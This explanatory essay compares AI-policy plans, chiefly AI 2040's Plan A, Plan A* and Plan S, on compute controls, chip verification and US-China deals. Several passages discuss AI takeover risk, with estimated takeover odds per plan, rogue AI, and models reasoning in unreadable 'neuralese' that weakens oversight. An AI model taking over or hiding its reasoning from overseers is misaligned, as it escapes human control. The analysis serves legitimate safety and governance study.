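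Advocacy is also less reliable than the 38-point difference suggests. The author cited a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, one of the most effective known forms of persuasion, shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. A single meeting with a minister's adviser is therefore unlikely to achieve much, and the author recommended repeated contact from several independent groups. When Anthropic's Mythos model drew officials' attention to AI risk in 2026, many of the officials the author met became more concerned about hacking but not about losing control of AI.

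Some critics worry that advocacy could make things worse. Dean Ball, a policy writer who takes superintelligence fairly seriously, fears that governments will lock in bad rules if they act too soon. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has argued that raising alarm without offering a concrete proposal can encourage people to join the race. An official convinced that superhuman AI is close may decide that the country must build it first. One reply is that advocates now have plenty of specific requests to make. A compute control can give an alarmed official an alternative to racing if its designers have worked out who must do what.

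A different objection is that political will may rise without much advocacy as the dangers become obvious, and that a lack of ways to verify an agreement will then hold governments back. The author answered that political will would probably rise too late and that basic verification methods were already good enough to start with. This answer is more convincing for a halt to data center construction than for a cap on training runs, which satellites cannot check.

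Work on verification belongs on both sides of the argument between research and advocacy. An American official who expects China to cheat has a good reason to refuse any agreement, even if they are very worried about AI. A tested inspection method would weaken that reason, so the engineers who build one may do as much to raise political will as the advocates who lobby the official.

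## Authors who expect AI soon and put compute first

Some authors who expect AI soon rank compute controls high, so an early date alone is not enough to push these controls down a plan. Leopold Aschenbrenner expected human-level AI in 2027, the same year as Hobbhahn, and made the supply of compute one of his main subjects. The AI Futures Project expects AI about as soon, and the first step of the plan it published in 2026 is to locate nearly every AI chip in the world.

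### A national build-up

Aschenbrenner worked on alignment at OpenAI before publishing *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He thought it strikingly plausible that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2027, and that automated researchers might then make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. He also projected from the growth of training clusters that by 2030 a single cluster would cost about a trillion dollars and use more than a fifth of US electricity production.

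He wanted these clusters built in the United States, even if that required looser permitting rules and more natural gas. He opposed building them in Middle Eastern autocracies, whose governments might steal the models or seize the chips. The aim was a lead over China of perhaps two years instead of two months, so that the United States would have time to slow down for safety at the most dangerous moment. He considered alignment a hard but solvable problem and expected the US government to take charge of the work by 2027 or 2028.

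Aschenbrenner dismissed an early arms-control treaty as fanciful. He argued that once both governments understood what superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) was worth, each would be tempted to break the treaty, because a few months' lead might be decisive. So he prioritized compute mainly as something to acquire. Only his wish to keep the clusters out of other governments' reach resembles a compute control. His essay shows that an author who expects AI in 2027 can still give compute a central place, but it doesn't show that such an author can give limits on everyone's compute a central place.

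### A deal to delay superintelligence

Those limits are central to *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project released on July 9, 2026. The lead author was Thomas Larsen, who had founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. His five co-authors included Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's executive director. They wrote it as a story that runs from 2027 to 2040. Without government action, superintelligence would arrive in about 2030, but in the story a deal between the United States and China delays it until 2040. The authors recommend the deal but don't predict it.

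In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains that its main convention is that the American government makes only good decisions, while other governments behave as they would in real life, including cheating when that benefits them. In the scenario, the US president proposes the deal in 2029. China accepts because it is also worried about job losses and rogue AI, and because it is losing the race and would be better off with an enforced tie.

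*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes how the two countries check each other. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100 equivalents (each the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip) declare their purchases, and chip factories and other suppliers declare their sales. Analysts from many countries compare the lists, and each side sends inspectors to the other's sites. Within a year, the accounts cover every company with more than 0.001 percent of the world's AI compute, or about 2,800 H100 equivalents.

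Inspectors can't trace about 1 percent of the chips sold, mostly because smugglers kept no record of their customers or because owners had retired the chips. Half of these chips turn up in data centers that analysts find in satellite images. Governments offer money and amnesty to anyone who reports the rest.

Meanwhile, every participant pauses new training runs. Companies can keep running their existing models, and each side installs devices in the other's data centers to check that the chips aren't training new ones. Most of the world joins by the end of the first year.

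This schedule is very fast for a treaty with inspections, since even New START took almost two years. The first version of the AI deal is simpler because a halt to all training needs fewer definitions than a cap. But Astral Codex Ten estimates that the monitoring technology alone would take one or two years to prepare, so the schedule is realistic only if someone starts that work before the governments agree.

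The count doesn't have to be perfect, but a hidden 1 percent would still be about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, so the plan relies on secret projects being slow. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, a team member described the case the team had modeled, a Chinese project with about 500,000 hidden H100 equivalents. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses about half of them for AI research. With only its hidden chips, the secret project would need until about 2044 to build superintelligence.

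### More chips and fewer new algorithms

When training resumes in 2030, the governments steer companies toward improving AI with larger training runs instead of better algorithms. Although the plan is meant to slow AI down, the world's AI compute grows from about 280 million H100 equivalents to 60 billion by 2034.

The main reason for putting compute first is that a government can switch off a data center but can't recall an algorithm. A new algorithm also helps every secret project if it leaks, which isn't true of a new data center under inspection. Hidden chips also matter less as the world's compute grows. A stock that was 1 percent of the total at the start of the deal would be about 0.005 percent by 2034.

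Scaling up familiar designs may also be safer. A company with plenty of chips can run a very large model that reasons in readable text, so it has less reason to try smaller models that reason in "neuralese," internal numbers that people can't read.

The plan tries to slow algorithmic progress by requiring companies to publish almost all their research, though not their model weights. A company gains less from a discovery it has to share. However, publication might also attract researchers who want credit for their work. Romeo Dean, a co-author, found this objection convincing when an interviewer raised a version of it, and he agreed that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

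A commenter on the announcement doubted that regulators could do it, and imagined an Indian company publishing a method in too little detail for anyone to reproduce. American officials suspect the method has made the company's AI more capable but can't prove it, and they are also dealing with complaints about biased models and harm to fish from an ocean data center. By the time they raise the matter with India, companies elsewhere have copied the method. The commenter thought such a system would slow algorithmic progress by no more than half and would reward whoever was most willing to bend the rules.

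If that is right, the plan is weakest in the parts that depend least on hardware. Officials can count every chip correctly and still disagree about whether a training technique is dangerous.

AI keeps improving until 2035, when it matches the best human experts in every field. The governments then stop making it more capable and spend about five years on alignment, with AI doing much of the research inside heavily guarded data centers. In 2040, people begin to hand over control.

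### If the deal breaks down

A large stock of chips is safe only while the deal holds. In case it breaks down, the authors propose "mutually assured compute destruction." China and the United States would each build new data centers where the other could easily attack them, China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese centers, and China would destroy the centers before losing them. The United States would do the same with its centers in Mongolia if China moved to seize them.

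In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson argues that this might not work and that the plan could then make things worse than if nobody had tried it. Compute in the scenario grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that ten times as much compute makes an AI-driven burst of software progress about five times as fast.

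| Year the deal breaks down | Compute relative to 2030 | Speed of the burst | A burst that would have taken one year in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | About two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 625 times | About 14 hours |

Inspectors who needed several days to notice a violation might therefore notice it too late. A country that cheated could also copy its new model out of the data centers before its rival destroyed them.

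Davidson was most worried that the rival would choose not to destroy anything. Under nuclear deterrence, neither side attacks because the other would attack back. The same fear of retaliation discourages each side from enforcing the AI deal. If the United States cheated and China destroyed the American data centers, China would lose its own. To prevent rapid rebuilding, the two sides would also have to destroy each other's chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. A Chinese leader who doubted the danger of misaligned AI would have strong reasons to hesitate for a few days, which might be long enough for the cheater to win. Davidson suggested that governments could program highly reliable AI to bomb the data centers without waiting for human approval.

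The authors knew about it before they published, and Larsen discussed it in a supplement. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, he concluded that building more data centers is a good idea only if fast scaling has large benefits and both verification and the threat of destruction are reliable. The reliability of the threat is the hardest condition to establish in advance, because nobody can test whether a future president would carry it out.

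### Plan A*: restricting the chips instead

A commenter from Lightcone, whose staff had spent months working on the scenario, preferred a version called Plan A*. It keeps much of the deal but reverses the treatment of hardware and software. Algorithms continue to improve, and governments slow AI by tightly restricting the chip supply. The commenter thought that in many cases this restriction alone would gain 15 to 30 years. One of the scenario's authors replied that the variant was among about five plans that could compete with Plan A.

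The case for restricting the supply of compute is mostly practical, since governments are better at controlling physical objects than at judging research. Restricting supply also avoids the build-up that worried Davidson. In a comment on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, another reader went further, arguing that the chips and factories are the real danger because they would make any future breakthrough, whether from AI or human researchers, far more explosive.

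Davidson leaned toward restricting chips first because that is easier to reverse. Governments could allow more chips later if software turned out to be the riskier route, but after allowing a huge build-up they would have to persuade companies to scrap extremely valuable data centers.

Unlike chips, however, better algorithms leak to secret projects. Davidson thought governments could reduce this problem by favoring algorithms that work well only at large scale, or that run badly on any hardware but the chips in inspected data centers. He also conceded that compact models with unreadable reasoning would be harder to align, and called this "a big deal."

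The commenter gave no calculation for the 15 to 30 years, and the figure depends on how much a shortage of chips slows research once AI does it. If governments froze the compute available for research and progress could reach at most twice today's pace, 15 years would bring no more than 30 years of progress at the current rate. If progress could reach 32 times today's pace, which is the ceiling when labor substitutes for compute somewhat better, 15 years could bring up to 480 years' worth. The claim is plausible if the ceiling is near twice today's pace, but if it is near 32 times, governments would also have to remove many of the chips already in use.

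### Plan S: stopping

The scenario also describes Plan S, an indefinite halt. A new president says nobody should build superintelligence, and China agrees. Governments track most existing chips to prevent their use in large training runs and ban research into better algorithms. People can still use the AI they have, and they get about twice as much of it because the chips no longer train new models. By the end of 2030, the halt covers 99 percent of the world's AI compute, and progress is at least ten times slower than before.

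The authors are sympathetic to this plan and think it might be better than their own. Its rules are simpler, so officials with little expertise are less likely to get them wrong. They still prefer Plan A because they expect a halt to collapse within a decade or so, after which the race would restart with little progress on alignment. Astral Codex Ten points to the record of arms control, where START and New START together lasted a few decades before New START expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years.

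The choice between the plans therefore depends largely on how long one expects a deal to last. If a deal had a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 60 percent chance of lasting ten years and a 28 percent chance of lasting 25. At 2 percent a year, the chances would be 82 and 60 percent. Someone who believes the 5 percent rate should want to use the time quickly, as Plan A does.

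One commenter proposed dismantling the chip industry, including its factories and the machines that print advanced chips, during the halt so that a collapse of the deal would be less dangerous. The commenter guessed that rebuilding the industry would take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to revive the deal. China's efforts to build the most advanced kind of printing machine give some idea of the difficulty. Another commenter noted that China had been trying since about 2019. It completed a prototype in 2025 with the help of former employees of the Dutch manufacturer ASML, and aimed to produce working chips by 2028.

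One of the scenario's authors thought this version might be as good as Plan A or better, but again raised the problem of secret projects. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips might be decisive in a world with almost no others, though it would hardly matter in a world with billions. The commenter replied that chips tend to fail after about five years and that the major powers would probably find and bomb such a project.

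Campaign groups and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had already proposed plans of this kind. *A Narrow Path*, published in 2024 by people at the campaign group ControlAI, is a plan to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, partly through licensing rules based on compute. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the institute drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict both the scale of AI training and dangerous AI research. Nate Soares, the institute's president, doubts that Plan A would work as written, because he expects people and AI working together on alignment to converge on wrong answers. But he thinks an attempt might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*.

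### Whether anyone would agree to it

The authors think Plan A is unlikely to happen. Lifland estimated how well each American response would work if the government began attempting it in early 2029, and five of the authors estimated how likely each response was. The plan letters only loosely match Greenblatt's, and Plan B here means sabotaging China's AI program.

| Response | Time from automated coding to AI capable of taking over | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance that it happens |
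|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A: verified deal | About 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| Plan B: sabotage | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| Plan C+: domestic regulation, with measures such as export controls | About 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| Plan C: the leading company slows down | About 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| Plan D: race | About 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

Lifland said he was not at all confident in the exact figures. If they are roughly right, domestic rules and export controls improve the odds only slightly over a voluntary slowdown by the leading company, and most of the benefit comes from including China.

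Some critics think even 3 percent is generous. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that inspectors can establish whether a country has broken a rule but can't give it a reason to keep the agreement as leaders, technology and the balance of power change. He also disputes the claim that the deal needs no trust, since each side must still trust the initial declarations, the monitoring devices and whoever settles disputes. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how governments would see each other's compute but not how they would decide what to allow. This gap is serious because, in the scenario, a government that dislikes another country's research talks to it, and they might agree on a ban. If they can't agree, the plan's main threat is the destruction of both countries' data centers, which is far out of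 proportion to most disputes.

Another commenter complained that the authors treat China as a single actor. A deal that makes ordinary Chinese citizens rich might still weaken Xi Jinping and the people around him, and they would have to sign it. The reply was that Chinese leaders risk losing much more power if the United States wins the race. That gives them a reason to negotiate, though it would disappear if China caught up.

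Other critics worry about what the deal would do if it succeeded. Séb Krier, a commentator on AI policy, warned against expanding state power in the name of transparency. The authors replied that they do not want to nationalize AI companies, and that the US government already has strong powers over them through export controls and the Defense Production Act. Transparency, they said, would let the public see how the government uses those powers. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with Kokotajlo, explain that under the deal each country would regulate its own companies and there would be no single world regulator.

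Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that governments could regulate AI chips without monitoring everyone's computers. The rules would cover specialized chips such as the H100, which costs about $40,000, and even hundreds of ordinary chips combined are a poor substitute for one. The argument is good for now, but it gets weaker as algorithms improve and dangerous AI needs less hardware.

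The authors also think a race would concentrate power more than their deal would, because it could leave one chief executive or president in command of superintelligence. Davidson worries that the deal would strengthen China. In the scenario, the United States' share of the world's compute falls from 80 percent before the deal to 35 percent by 2040, while China's rises from 8 percent to 20 percent. China would also have access to every published algorithm. If the deal then broke down and nobody destroyed the data centers, China would be much more likely to win than it is today, and Davidson fears that its victory would produce a global dictator. He still thinks the plan reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it increases the risk of such a dictatorship.

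### Compute controls without a treaty

The AI Futures Project has since put more emphasis on measures that don't need China's consent. In August 2026 it suggested that the United States might start with domestic rules and later extend them into an international agreement. Slowing American companies would also slow China somewhat, since Chinese companies would have fewer advanced models to learn from and fewer algorithms to steal.

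One of its tentative options would require companies to devote perhaps 70 percent of their compute to serving outside customers and 25 percent to safety work that others can inspect, leaving 5 percent for everything else. In September, Kokotajlo told a US Senate subcommittee that the leading companies spend about half of their compute on AI research, and he recommended cutting that to about 10 percent. If the project is right that ten times as much compute makes research about five times as fast, this fivefold cut would make research about three times slower.

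Such a rule could fit a short timeline much better than a treaty. It would also restrict experiments and automated researchers, which a cap on the largest training runs would not. But it would not cover chips in other countries, and regulators would need to know how each company uses its chips.

The project's forecasts also directly test whether an earlier date makes compute a lower priority. In AI 2040, companies would automate AI research in 2030 if nobody intervened. The forecasters' November 2026 update moved roughly that milestone to 2027, so a deal first proposed in 2029 would come too late. They still called for a pause and then an international agreement, rather than measures companies could take alone, so the earlier date changed the order of the controls but did not remove them.

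### What separates the two groups

| | Authors who rank compute controls low or make them conditional | Authors who put compute near the center | Does it separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Hobbhahn: 2027. Clymer: early 2028 at the latest. Greenblatt: 15% by the start of 2029 | Aschenbrenner: 2027. AI 2040: 2030, though Kokotajlo gives about 50% by the end of 2028 | No |
| Difficulty of alignment | Hobbhahn: no breakthroughs, but careful use of current methods might be enough. Greenblatt: 45% risk of takeover in a near-race | Aschenbrenner: solvable. Kokotajlo: 90% risk in a race. Soares: current methods will fail | Partly |
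| Expected government action | Hobbhahn: no major laws. Clymer: little political will. Bowman: heavy involvement, but late | Aschenbrenner: a government project by 2027 or 2028. AI 2040: 3–15% chance of its deal | Not consistently |
| Intended reader | Mostly AI companies and safety researchers | US policymakers and other governments | Yes, with exceptions |

Views about alignment separate the people who want to limit everyone's compute from Aschenbrenner, who wanted the United States to have more. These views also affect how valuable a deal seems. Moving one percentage point of probability from a race to the deal lowers the overall risk of takeover by 0.26 points on Greenblatt's estimates and by at least 0.6 points on Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo therefore has more than twice as much reason to work on a deal that both men consider unlikely.

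Expectations about governments matter less than Hobbhahn's plan suggested. The AI Futures Project is nearly as pessimistic about governments as he was, but it chose what to include in its plan differently. Hobbhahn included only what he thought companies could achieve under the conditions he expected, while the AI Futures Project recommended what it thought governments should do and then estimated how likely they were to do it. Hobbhahn first thought the scenario needed too many unlikely things to go right, but then decided that this reflected the difficulty of the problem. He called the scenario a good plan and hoped to see much more work on it, so he evidently had no objection in principle to putting compute first.

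Greenblatt belongs to both groups, so he provides the closest thing to a controlled comparison. In October 2025 he advised people to focus on situations in which governments do little. Nine months later he was an author of AI 2040, which recommends that governments track almost every AI chip. His expected date had moved somewhat closer by then, and he still thought Plan A was unlikely, but he thought something like it was worth pushing for. His earlier advice was about where individuals should direct their effort, while AI 2040 was about what the US government should do.

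The intended reader only partly explains why some authors put compute first. Karnofsky wrote for governments in February 2023 but still postponed compute controls, because he doubted that governments would use them well. Authors also choose their readers, and someone who already believes that companies can't solve the problem has a good reason to write for a government.
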